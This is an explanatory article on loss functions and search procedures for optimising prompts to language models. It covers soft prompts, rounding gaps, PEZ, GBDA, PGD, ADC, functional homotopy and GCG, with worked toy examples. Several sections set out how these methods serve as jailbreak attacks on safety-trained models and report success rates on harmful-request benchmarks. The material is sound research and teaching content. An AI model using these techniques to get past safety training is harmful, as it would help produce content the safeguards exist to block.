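# Loss functions and search procedures in optimising prompts for language models

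## What do the loss and the search procedure each do?

Prompt optimisation uses an algorithm to find input text that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. The person running it chooses a loss, which is a number that scores each candidate text, and a search procedure (or optimiser), which is an algorithm that looks for a text with a low loss. Some researchers use the method for everyday tasks. *BayesPO* (2026), for example, presents it as a way to adapt a model to a task when changing the model itself would be costly or undesirable. Others use it to find attacks, which are inputs that make a safety-trained model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG uses gradients to shortlist changes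 to the text, then computes the exact loss for each one. *Claudini* (2026), a paper on automating the design of such attacks, counts more than 30 descendants of GCG.

### Tokens and predictions

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and a program called a tokenizer cuts text into them. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared tokenizers whose vocabularies range from about 32,000 to 262,000 entries. They cut the same text quite differently, and most use fewer tokens for English than for other languages. On seven tokenizers of widely used 2026 models, French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English for the same content.

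The model represents each token as a vector of real numbers called an embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. The lookup is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. In a vocabulary of four tokens, the one-hot vector for the third is (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table gives the third row. Writing the lookup this way turns the choice of a token into a vector, which calculus can work on.

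The model computes a score for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show this with a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With random drawing, the same prompt can lead to many different answers, each with its own probability.

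### Fixed weights and a changing input

Training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this includes the embeddings. The method works because weights are continuous, so a weight is still valid after a small step in any direction.

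Prompt optimisation keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the input text, which in turn changes the activations, the internal vectors that the model computes from the text. Text is discrete, so there is no token halfway between "chat" and "chien", and a small step away from one token usually doesn't lead to anything that could be typed.

Intermediate methods freeze the model and run gradient descent on the embeddings of the prompt. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes them as a first wave. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, calls the resulting vectors soft tokens because they can lie anywhere in the embedding space and need not match any entry in the vocabulary. A person with only a chat window cannot enter them. *BayesPO* calls finding actual tokens "a hard combinatorial search problem".

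### The true goal and its stand-in

The true goal is the behaviour that the person optimising the prompt wants from the model. The loss is a proxy for this goal, and the search procedure proposes token sequences and keeps some of them in order to lower the loss. Zou and colleagues treat the loss, the optimisation and the data (the requests on which the prompt has to work) as separate choices. *Claudini* represents an attack method as a function that takes a model and a target text and returns a string of optimised tokens. The true goal affects the function's output only through the target text, which somebody chose beforehand.

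Suppose somebody wants a model to answer English questions entirely in French, and tries to achieve this by adding a suffix of 20 optimised tokens after each question. A plain request for French would normally work, but the example is harmless and its results are easy to check. The direct way to score a suffix is to generate many answers and count the French ones. This is slow, since each answer may run to hundreds of tokens. It also gives the search little information, because each answer only passes or fails, and a suffix that nearly worked gets the same zero as a hopeless one.

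Training a classifier poses the same difficulty. The number of mistakes it makes is a step function, flat almost everywhere, so engineers train on a smooth quantity instead and hope that the mistakes fall with it. In prompt optimisation, the smooth quantity is usually the probability of a target string, the exact text that the model should produce. *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending models against optimised suffixes, calls the resulting loss a "differentiable proxy" for a discrete objective. In the French example, the target string is "Bien sûr" ("Of course").

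### The token-forcing loss

Write c for the question and any surrounding text, x for the suffix, and t₁, …, t_T for the tokens of the target string. The model produces the whole target with a probability equal to a product: the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L(x) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | c, x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), with i running from 1 to T.

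*Claudini* calls this the token-forcing loss. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Bien sûr" into two tokens and, after some suffix, the model gives "Bien" a probability of 0.75 and "sûr" a probability of 0.8 when it follows "Bien". The two terms are 0.29 and 0.22 (with natural logarithms), so the loss is 0.51, which equals −log 0.6 because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to begin with the target string, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of that string falls towards zero.

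A summed loss of 0.51 always corresponds to a probability of 0.6 for the whole target string, however many tokens it has. If the loss is averaged per token, as is usual in training, the corresponding probability depends on the number of tokens, and an average of 0.51 over two tokens corresponds to a probability of only 0.36. The difference matters when comparing models, because their tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. By Serval's count, the same French news text takes about 71,000 tokens with Mistral's tokenizer and 122,000 with Anthropic's.

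The loss also takes little compute to evaluate. Because the target string is known in advance, one can feed it to the model together with the prompt and get the probabilities of all its tokens in a single pass, without generating an answer.

Zou and colleagues used an affirmative prefix as the target, which is the compliant opening of an answer, such as "Sure, here is". They expected a model that began this way to continue. They did not use a complete answer because it would prescribe one text where many would do, and it would fit only one request, whereas they wanted a suffix that works on many. Their target strings also repeat the request, because they saw that if the target is only the word "Sure", a suffix like "Nevermind, tell me a joke" can raise its probability while discarding the original request.

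"Bien sûr" has the same weakness. The suffix "Begin with 'Bien sûr', then continue in English" could bring the loss close to zero without producing any answers entirely in French.

### Two suffixes, two kinds of failure

Take two candidate suffixes, with invented numbers.

| | Probability of opening with "Bien sûr" | Token-forcing loss | Probability of a wholly French answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
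| Suffix B | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.5 |

After suffix A, the model often begins with "Bien sûr" and then switches to English. After suffix B, it answers in French half the time, but many of those answers begin with "Voici" or "Pour", which get no credit under this loss. Given these two candidates, a perfect search returns A, because A has a loss of 0.51 and B has a loss of 1.61. The person then gets French answers 10% of the time instead of the 50% that B would give. More computing power would not help, and a weaker search that missed A and returned B would have given a better result.

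The negative log probability of a wholly French answer is a loss that fits the goal exactly. If it could be computed, A would score 2.30 and B 0.69, so the loss would correctly rank B as better. But a search that changes one token at a time and keeps only changes that lower the loss could still get stuck at A. It would stop there if every single-token change to A raised the loss, and it could not jump to B if B differed from A in all 20 positions. The person would again end up with A and 10% French answers, but this time the remedy would be a better search, such as one that restarts from several places or sometimes accepts a change that raises the loss.

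Akar ran a real experiment like this one, with German instead of French. For each of 30 English prompts, GCG ran for 250 steps to search for a 20-token suffix. With the token-forcing loss, the target string was "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"). These suffixes produced German answers to 11 of the 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 25 on Qwen3-1.7B, which are small open models from Google and Alibaba respectively.

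Akar then kept the search but replaced the target string in the loss with a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations computed from the average difference between German and English examples. Adding this vector to the activations pushes the model towards German. The new loss measured the squared distance between the activations a suffix produced and those the vector would have produced. The counts rose to 26 on Gemma and 29 on Qwen.

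This bachelor's thesis uses 30 prompts and mostly a single random seed, and Akar notes that other German phrases might have made better targets. The gap of four answers on Qwen could easily be chance, though the gap of fifteen on Gemma is much harder to attribute to chance. The counts alone are not enough to tell why the target string failed in 19 Gemma cases. GCG may have failed to force the German opening, or Gemma may have produced the opening and then continued in English.

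### How many suffixes there are

A perfect search is possible only in theory. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 positions to fill, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that scored a billion of them every second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to score them all. With 262,000 tokens, the largest vocabulary that Serval covered, the count rises to about 10¹⁰⁸.

Real searches look at a tiny part of this. Akar's runs scored 512 candidates at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 in total, and Zou and colleagues scored the same number per step for 500 steps, or 256,000. Even with the smaller vocabulary, a single suffix has about 640,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token, which is more than either search scored. The result therefore depends heavily on the rule for choosing which candidates to score, and when a search stops, nobody can normally tell how much lower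 the loss could have gone.

### Access and success rates

The losses and searches a person can use depend on their access to the model. GCG needs white-box access, which means access to the weights and therefore to the gradients. Calculating the token-forcing loss requires only the probabilities of the target tokens. Somebody who sees only the text of the answers has neither gradients nor probabilities, and has to rely on estimates from samples. These limits apply to finding a suffix. Once found, the suffix is ordinary text, and Akar points out that it works without any access to the model's internals, whereas a steering vector needs such access at every step of the answer. An attacker can therefore optimise a suffix on an open model and try it on a closed one, as Zou and colleagues did.

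The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the optimised prompt produces the behaviour sought. The term is used even when the task is harmless. In the French example, the expected rate is 10% for suffix A and 50% for suffix B, whatever their losses. When Zou and colleagues sought an exact string, they counted only that string as a success. For a type of behaviour, they counted any reasonable attempt, which they say may take human judgement to identify. For suffixes meant to work on many requests, they also reported the rate on requests not used in the optimisation.

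Researchers often use a judge, a model that scores whether a response shows the behaviour sought, and the choice of judge can change the result a great deal. Akar also used the activation loss to steer Gemma-2-2B away from refusing 22 harmful requests. It worked on 20 of them according to a simple check for stock refusal phrases, but on 6 according to HarmBench, a classifier that detects actual harmful compliance.

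## Why does ordinary gradient descent not produce usable tokens?

Gradient descent can lower the loss of a prompt without difficulty if it changes the prompt's embeddings instead of its tokens. Take the 20-token suffix for French answers. Write P for its 20 embeddings, L(P) for the token-forcing loss they give and η for a small step size. With the weights frozen, one repeats the update

P ← P − η ∇L(P),

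where the gradient ∇L(P) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss falls much as it does in training. But the vectors leave the embedding table at the first step, and nothing in the update brings them back. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the inputs that somebody could type are 32,000 isolated points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The low point that gradient descent finds will almost never be one of them.

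### Soft prompts

People who run a model on their own hardware can skip the embedding table and feed it vectors directly. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, called such vectors a soft prompt and the method prompt tuning. They froze T5, a family of Google models, and used gradient descent to train only the vectors placed before the embedded input. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, this matched retraining all the weights once the model had 11 billion weights. In that model, a five-token soft prompt has only 20,480 trainable numbers, and even a single vector worked well.

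The same freedom helps attackers. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that optimising the embeddings triggered harmful behaviour in open models more efficiently than searching for tokens or fine-tuning. They also recovered information that the models had supposedly unlearned.

A soft prompt works only on the model it was optimised for. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* that another model's embeddings may differ in length and arrangement. Using the French suffix in a chat window also requires turning its vectors into tokens, and the obvious way is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

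The nearest tokens can be almost unrelated to what the vectors do. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large. They added a penalty to the loss that pulled the vectors towards an unrelated text, either the instructions for another task or a random sentence. Over 62 such texts, the prompts for classifying film reviews averaged 91.9% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without the penalty. Their nearest tokens reproduced the unrelated text almost word for word.

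The same sentence can therefore be the nearest text to both a soft prompt that classifies sentiment well and one that classifies topics well. Rounding the two soft prompts would give identical tokens, which can't do both jobs. Khashabi and colleagues deliberately built these prompts to have this property, so an ordinary soft prompt may not be as misleading. But the vectors were already close to real tokens and still behaved differently from them, so keeping a solution close to real tokens does not ensure that it will still work after rounding.

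### The rounding gap

A continuous relaxation replaces discrete tokens with real-valued vectors or mixtures so that gradient descent can run. The rounding gap is the rise in loss when the continuous solution is converted back to actual tokens. A one-dimensional example shows how it arises. Suppose that an embedding is a single number, that the prompt is one token long and that the vocabulary has two tokens, at 1 and 2. Let the loss be

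L(x) = 10(x − 1.4)² for x below 1.4, and L(x) = (x − 1.4)² for x of 1.4 or more.

Starting at 2 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves to 1.88, then to 1.78, and approaches 1.4, where the loss is zero. Rounding then picks token 1, which is 0.4 away, over token 2, which is 0.6 away. But the loss rises much more steeply to the left of 1.4, so it is 1.6 at token 1 and only 0.36 at token 2. If this is a token-forcing loss, the target string has a probability of 100% at the optimum, 20% at token 1 and 70% at token 2.

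If a single position had two plausible tokens, one could try both, but 20 such positions give about a million combinations. The tokens can't be chosen independently either, because the effect of each depends on the others.

Many methods use a different relaxation, in which each position holds a mixture of tokens. The mixture has one weight per vocabulary entry, the weights add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings. A one-hot vector is the special case with all the weight on one token. Using mixtures rules out vectors far from every token, but converting the result to a single token can still give the wrong one. In the example, the best mixture is 60% token 1 and 40% token 2, which gives 1.4, and its heaviest token is again the wrong one. In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) also found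 that the loss on real models rose sharply when they replaced each optimised mixture with its heaviest token.

### Taking the gradient at real tokens

One remedy is to round after every step instead of once at the end. Writing Proj for the replacement of each vector by the nearest embedding, the update becomes

P ← Proj(P − η ∇L(P)).

In the example, this gets stuck immediately. A step from 2 leads to 1.88, which rounds back to 2, and the next step does the same. A larger step size of 0.5 leads to 1.4, which rounds to 1. The slope there is steep, so the next step goes to 5, which rounds to 2, and the search alternates between the two tokens forever. Wen and colleagues describe this kind of stagnation in earlier methods, which needed careful tuning of the step size to avoid it.

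Their own method, PEZ, keeps a continuous prompt P in the background and rounds a copy of it to measure the gradient:

P′ = Proj(P), then P ← P − η ∇L(P′).

The idea comes from training neural networks with binary weights, where engineers store a continuous version of each weight and let small changes build up until the rounded value flips. In the example, the slope at token 2 is 1.2, so with a step size of 0.1 the background value falls by 0.12 per step, from 2 to 1.40 in five steps. The nearest token is now 1, where the slope is −8, so the next step raises the value to 2.20. Token 2 is then the nearest token for another six steps. PEZ thus spends most of its time at the better token, because the steep slope at the worse one quickly moves the value away.

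However, the run never settles. PEZ as published returns the tokens nearest to the final value of P, so a run of exactly five steps would return token 1. Scoring the rounded prompts during the run and keeping the best avoids this, as *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) does after 3,000 steps of PEZ.

A second weakness is that the gradient at a token describes the loss only near that token. PEZ keeps applying the slope from token 2 even though the background value has already reached 1.52, where the true slope is far smaller. In a real embedding space, the next token may be far away, and the slope may predict its loss poorly.

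Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on the film-review task with GPT-2 Large. Accuracy was about 81% with a bare template, 88% with a PEZ prompt and 93% with a soft prompt, so PEZ achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's improvement. The remaining five-point gap may come from the restriction to tokens or from the search missing better ones, and the experiment can't show which. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, report that PEZ underperformed at attacking safety-trained models.

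### Sampling mixtures that resemble tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, had earlier proposed optimising a probability distribution over prompts, in a method they called GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack). For every position i and every vocabulary token j, GBDA stores an adjustable score θᵢⱼ. At each step it draws a random mixture with weights

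πᵢⱼ = exp((θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T).

This is a softmax with two additions. The gᵢⱼ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, and T is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights spread. At a high temperature the mixture is close to uniform. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the Gumbel noise has the convenient property that token j then wins with exactly the probability that an ordinary softmax of the scores would give it. The model receives the averaged embeddings, and gradient descent adjusts the scores:

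θ ← θ − η ∇L(π).

This works because π is a smooth function of θ once the noise has been drawn.

In the two-token example, sampling at a low temperature removes the problem. Almost every draw is very close to 1 or 2, so 1.4 rarely comes up. If token 1 has probability q, the average loss is about 1.6q + 0.36(1 − q). This is lowest when q is zero, so the method ends at token 2. At a high temperature, most draws are blends, and scores that produce good blends can have the lowest average loss even if the separate tokens are bad.

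Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the final samples can fail even when the loss is low, because the smooth loss only approximates the discrete one. They therefore draw samples until one works or they reach a limit. This made text classifiers fail. For example, the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 Google model, at sorting news articles by topic fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. But the attack only has to produce a wrong label, and any wrong label counts, which is much easier than making a chat model begin its reply with a particular string.

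Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that GBDA barely reached a meaningful probability for the target on the harder task. They point out that the Gumbel noise makes each draw look like a single token, but nothing forces the underlying probabilities to concentrate on one token. A position's probability may still be split among dozens of tokens at the end, so every draw gives a different suffix and few of them work.

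Hu and colleagues identify another difficulty with any method that gets its weights from a softmax. The gradient for a token's score is proportional to that token's current weight, so once the weight is close to zero, the score barely changes, even if the token would now be a good choice.

Cakar and colleagues returned to this approach in 2026 with Soft-GCG. It uses the same sampling formula but lowers the temperature during the run, either linearly from 2.0 to 0.1 or in three phases that end at 0.01. The early steps explore blends of many tokens, and the later ones push each position towards a single token. Finally, the method takes the highest-scoring token at each position, which gives one suffix instead of a distribution.

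They also tried a loss that requires each target token's logit to exceed every other token's by at least 5. The margin is meant to let the suffix still produce the target if the final conversion to discrete tokens weakens it slightly.

Cakar and colleagues expected to need GCG after Soft-GCG to repair the damage from rounding, which they call the "projection gap". On Llama-2, a 2023 Meta model, they found these extra steps unnecessary, and Soft-GCG took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG. The evidence that the gap had closed is indirect, because they produced only one suffix per configuration in the main runs and counted an answer as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase. In another of the paper's experiments, GCG suffixes scored 76% on this kind of check but 0% with the HarmBench classifier.

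On Google's Gemma 3 models, which came out in 2025, success by the same phrase check fell steeply with size:

| Gemma 3 model | Soft-GCG success rate (no refusal phrase) |
|---|---|
| 270 million weights | 100% |
| 1 billion | 58% |
| 4 billion | 34% |
| 12 billion | 0% |

The first figure is inflated because the smallest model became incoherent, and incoherent text contains no refusals. The last has at least two possible explanations: the larger model may have better safety training, or the search may have been too short for the problem. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix needs about 5.2 million scores, compared with 640,000 for Llama-2. Cakar and colleagues say they could not isolate the effect of vocabulary size.

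### Projecting the mixtures back

Geisler and colleagues dropped the scores and the noise and optimised the mixture weights directly. Their method adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers, where pixel values are close enough to continuous for rounding to matter little. Write X for the mixtures, with one row per position. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Take a gradient step, X ← X − α ∇L(X), with step size α.
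2. Turn each row back into a valid mixture. The algorithm subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the row adds up to 1.
3. If a row is too evenly spread, concentrate it. This is the entropy projection.
4. Take the heaviest token in each row, compute the exact loss of the resulting text and store the text if it is the best so far.

The second step already removes many tokens. Suppose a row is (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) after the gradient step. Subtracting 0.1 from each entry gives (0.6, 0.4, −0.2), and setting the negative entry to zero gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), so the third token drops out. A softmax would leave it with a small positive weight. A dropped token can return at a later step, because its gradient does not shrink with its weight.

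The entropy projection measures spread as 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, which is zero for a single token. For (0.6, 0.4) it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. If the permitted maximum is 0.32, the projection moves the row away from the even split (0.5, 0.5) until it reaches (0.8, 0.2). The method adjusts the maximum over the course of the run. (The pseudocode in the paper has the test for this step the wrong way round: it would leave (0.6, 0.4) alone and spread out rows that are already concentrated, contrary to the stated purpose.)

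Concentrating a mixture can also lock in the wrong token. In the two-token example, the mixture (0.6, 0.4) gives the continuous optimum, 1.4. The entropy projection moves it to (0.8, 0.2), which gives 1.2 and favours token 1. With a step size of 0.1, the next gradient step returns to (0.6, 0.4), the projection moves it back to (0.8, 0.2), and the cycle repeats indefinitely. A step size of 0.2 is large enough to cross the midpoint, so the gradient step reaches (0.4, 0.6), the projection moves it to (0.2, 0.8), and the search settles on token 2. Geisler and colleagues vary the step size during the run and restart from the best text found so far when progress stalls.

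On an example prompt for Falcon, an open model from 2023, PGD narrowed each position from about 65,000 possible tokens to about 10, but it still sometimes took many iterations to find a better text. Geisler and colleagues conclude that effective tokens are much harder to find than effective mixtures.

The benefit of the entropy projection itself is uncertain. Adding it lowered the average loss on Vicuna, another open model from 2023, from 0.085 to 0.078, but the standard errors were around 0.01. The researchers attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to optimising the mixture weights directly. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same cycle of gradient step, projection, rounding and storing the best text, but computes the loss from sampled answers.

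### Tightening as the loss falls

Hu and colleagues tie the tightness of the constraint to the progress of the search. Their method is called ADC, for adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation. It also starts from mixtures over the whole vocabulary and takes gradient steps. After each step, it counts how many target tokens the model would still get wrong, calls this number m, and computes

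S = eᵐ.

It then keeps roughly the S largest weights at each position, sets the others to zero and rescales the kept weights to add up to 1. With ten wrong target tokens, S is about 22,000 and the constraint hardly matters. With three, S is about 20, and with none it is 1, so each position keeps a single token. Since S is usually not a whole number, some positions keep one more token than others. With one wrong token, for example, S is 2.7, so in a 20-token suffix 14 randomly chosen positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two.

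The constraint loosens again if trimming the mixtures makes the model get a target token wrong, because m rises and more tokens become available at the next step. But the schedule depends on the length of the target. In the earlier example, "Bien sûr" has only two tokens, so S could never exceed 7.4 and the search would be tightly constrained from the start.

To test the adaptive rule, Hu and colleagues compared it with fixed limits on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. The success rates, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, were:

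| Tokens kept at each position | Vicuna | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| Always 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| Always 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

A limit of one token leaves the search little room to explore, while a limit of three leaves a mixture that must be rounded at the end. This rounding did no harm on Vicuna but apparently ruined the result on Llama-2, so the size of the rounding gap evidently depends on the model as well as the method.

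ADC can get stuck in the same way as PGD, because keeping only the heaviest token in a mixture may discard a better one. It relies on 16 separate starting points, a large step size and strong momentum, so each step mostly continues in the direction of the previous ones. Without momentum, its success rate on Llama-2 fell from 96.2% to 4.0%.

The large step size becomes a disadvantage near the end, when the loss is low and only small corrections remain. Hu and colleagues therefore built a variant that runs ADC from eight starting points and, if that fails, gives the best suffix to GCG for 100 more steps. The variant made almost no difference for ordinary requests on Llama-2, but it raised the success rate from 32.6% to 75.4% when the model had to produce an exact string. In many of these cases, continuous search had come close, and GCG fixed the remaining errors by swapping tokens.

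### Changing the weights to make the search easier

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, apply gradient descent to the model's weights rather than to a relaxed prompt. The prompt consists of real tokens throughout, so there is no rounding gap. They write the loss as F(p, x), where p stands for the weights and x for the tokens, and change each in turn.

The method first fixes an arbitrary suffix, such as 20 exclamation marks, and fine-tunes a copy of the model until that suffix gives a low loss. Fine-tuning is gradient descent on the weights, so it works normally. During fine-tuning, the method saves checkpoints from the original weights p₀ to the final weights pₜ. For the French task, the last checkpoint would answer in French whatever the suffix, and each earlier checkpoint would be a little less likely to do so.

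The second stage goes through the checkpoints in reverse. At checkpoint pᵢ, it starts with the suffix xᵢ₊₁ that worked on the easier model pᵢ₊₁. It picks a position, tries random tokens there, keeps the best one and repeats this until F(pᵢ, xᵢ) is below a chosen threshold. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so a suffix that works on one should need only small changes to work on the next. The search ends at p₀ with a suffix for the original model. In mathematics, a homotopy is a continuous change from one function to another, here from an easy loss to a hard one.

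Wang and colleagues also prove that finding the best input is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the model. They show that a two-layer network can represent a type of logic puzzle that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular trained model is hard to search. It suggests that a fast method has to exploit something specific about the problem. Their method exploits the smooth way the weights can change.

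They tested the method on 200 harmful requests, using HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The table gives the success rates after 1,000 iterations.

| Search | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random token swaps on the original model | 37.5% | 47.0% |
| Random token swaps along the checkpoints | 99.5% | 76.5% |
| GCG on the original model | 63.5% | 59.0% |

The first two rows use the same kind of token swaps but differ in whether the search passes through easier models, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that the checkpoints help. On Llama-3, the advantage took time to appear. After 500 iterations, the method succeeded 46.0% of the time and GCG 44.5%. On Mistral and Vicuna, all three searches succeeded at least 98.5% of the time within 500 iterations, so there was little room for a difference.

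These counts exclude the compute for fine-tuning and the storage for the checkpoints. To limit both, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one series of checkpoints for the whole test set instead of one per request, and used binary search to choose which checkpoints to visit. Consecutive models in the experiments were therefore further apart than in the theory, where they differ by a single gradient step.

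The fine-tuning data also mattered. When Wang and colleagues trained the copy to begin with "Sure, here is", it often learned to produce that line and nothing useful after it, and the judge rejected the answer. Training on about 8,000 examples from an existing collection of attack attempts reduced this problem, but the checkpoints closest to the original model remained hard to attack.

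## How do token-by-token search methods work?

The random swaps in *Functional Homotopy* avoid the rounding gap by replacing one real token with another at each step. A 20-token suffix has roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and it is hard to choose which to try because computing the exact loss for each one takes a pass through the model. The best-known methods avoid most of these passes by using the gradient to pick a few promising swaps.

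### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of swaps in this way to make a classifier mislabel news articles after small changes to their characters. The calculation is the same for tokens. Suppose a position in the prompt holds token a. Replacing a with b subtracts 1 from entry a of the one-hot vector and adds 1 to entry b. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector has one entry per vocabulary token. Write G(a) and G(b) for the entries of the two tokens. If the loss followed a straight line from one token to the other, the swap would change it by

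ΔL ≈ G(b) − G(a).

This is a first-order estimate because it uses only the slope at the current token. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at this position, and E(a) and E(b) are the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, then G(b) = g · E(b). The estimate is therefore g · (E(b) − E(a)), the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding.

One forward pass through the model gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every position. Together they give an estimate of how much each of the 640,000 swaps would change the loss. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses these estimates to choose its changes. It looks for the largest rise in the loss because it is designed to make a classifier fail, whereas a prompt optimiser looks for the largest fall. On average, HotFlip changed about 4% of an article's characters to get a wrong label.

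### How the estimate can mislead

As with PEZ, the slope at one token can be a poor guide to the loss at another. Take a position where the embedding is a single number e and the loss is

L(e) = (e − 1)².

The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. Two other tokens are available, at 1 and 3.

| Swap to the token at | Estimated change in loss | True change | Loss after the swap |
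|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 | 4 |

Ranking by gradient puts the token at 3 first, although swapping it in makes the loss worse. The slope at 0 correctly indicates that the loss falls to the right, but not that it rises again after 1. If this is a token-forcing loss, the target string has a probability of 37% now, 100% with the token at 1 and 2% with the token at 3.

Expanding the square gives L(e) = 1 − 2e + e². The estimate keeps the −2e and drops the e², so its error is 1 for the nearer token and 9 for the farther one. Losses in real models have more complicated shapes, but the estimate still becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

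A search that relied only on the estimate would choose the token at 3. Computing the exact loss for both tokens takes two forward passes and shows that the token at 1 has the lower loss. This works only if the token at 1 is on the shortlist, and a shortlist of one would contain only the token at 3.

### AutoPrompt adds an exact check

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradients to shortlist tokens and then evaluated the shortlist exactly. They wanted to find out what BERT and the similar model RoBERTa had already learned in training. Both models fill in blanks in a text. To classify a film review, AutoPrompt adds a few optimised tokens and a blank after the review. The loss is low if the model fills the blank with words that indicate the correct label. The optimised tokens are the same for every review.

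At each step, AutoPrompt takes one position and uses the gradient on a batch of film reviews to estimate how each possible token there would affect the loss. It shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates, computes their exact losses on a separate batch, and keeps the best one. This takes k forward passes, with k set to 10 or 100 for the film reviews. With the resulting prompt, RoBERTa classified 91% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

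### The steps of GCG

GCG extends the shortlist to every position. Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, 256 candidate tokens for each, 512 exact evaluations per step and 500 steps. For the French example, the search could start from 20 exclamation marks and repeat the following steps:

1. Feed the question, the current suffix and the target string "Bien sûr" to the model. Compute the token-forcing loss and its gradient with respect to the 20 one-hot vectors.
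2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. This gives 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps by choosing a position at random and then a random token from its shortlist.
4. Compute the exact loss of each of the 512 resulting suffixes.
5. Make the swap with the lowest loss.

The search can rank tokens for the shortlist by G(b) alone because G(a) is the same for every replacement at a given position. The shortlist contains 0.8% of a 32,000-token vocabulary, and each step scores about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps.

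Scoring all 640,000 swaps at each step instead of 512 would take 1,250 times as many evaluations, or 320 million instead of 256,000 over 500 steps. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full GCG run on Llama-2 7B took 49 minutes on one consumer graphics card. At the same speed, trying every swap would take about six weeks.

In each step, GCG uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist candidates, then uses the exact loss to choose one. Only the shortlisting needs a gradient, so a loss that provides only a number can still be used for the final choice. The shortlist and the final choice can also be based on different quantities.

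The published algorithm picks the best of the 512 swaps and makes it even if it raises the loss. GCG can therefore move on from a suffix that every available swap would make worse, but the last suffix of a run may not be the best. Zou and colleagues used the suffix with the lowest loss from each run when they tested on other models.

To find a suffix that works on many requests, GCG adds up the gradients from all the requests to shortlist candidates, then adds up the losses to choose among them. Zou and colleagues scale the gradients first so that one request with a very large gradient does not determine the whole shortlist. They start with one request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. This gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start.

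When a prompt found by the search is entered as text, the tokenizer can split neighbouring tokens differently, so the model receives different tokens from those the search scored. In the Faster-GCG experiments, the usual starting text, a row of exclamation marks, did not split as intended on Llama-3.1, so Faster-GCG used a different one. It also limited the search to tokens made of printable ASCII characters.

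### One position or all of them

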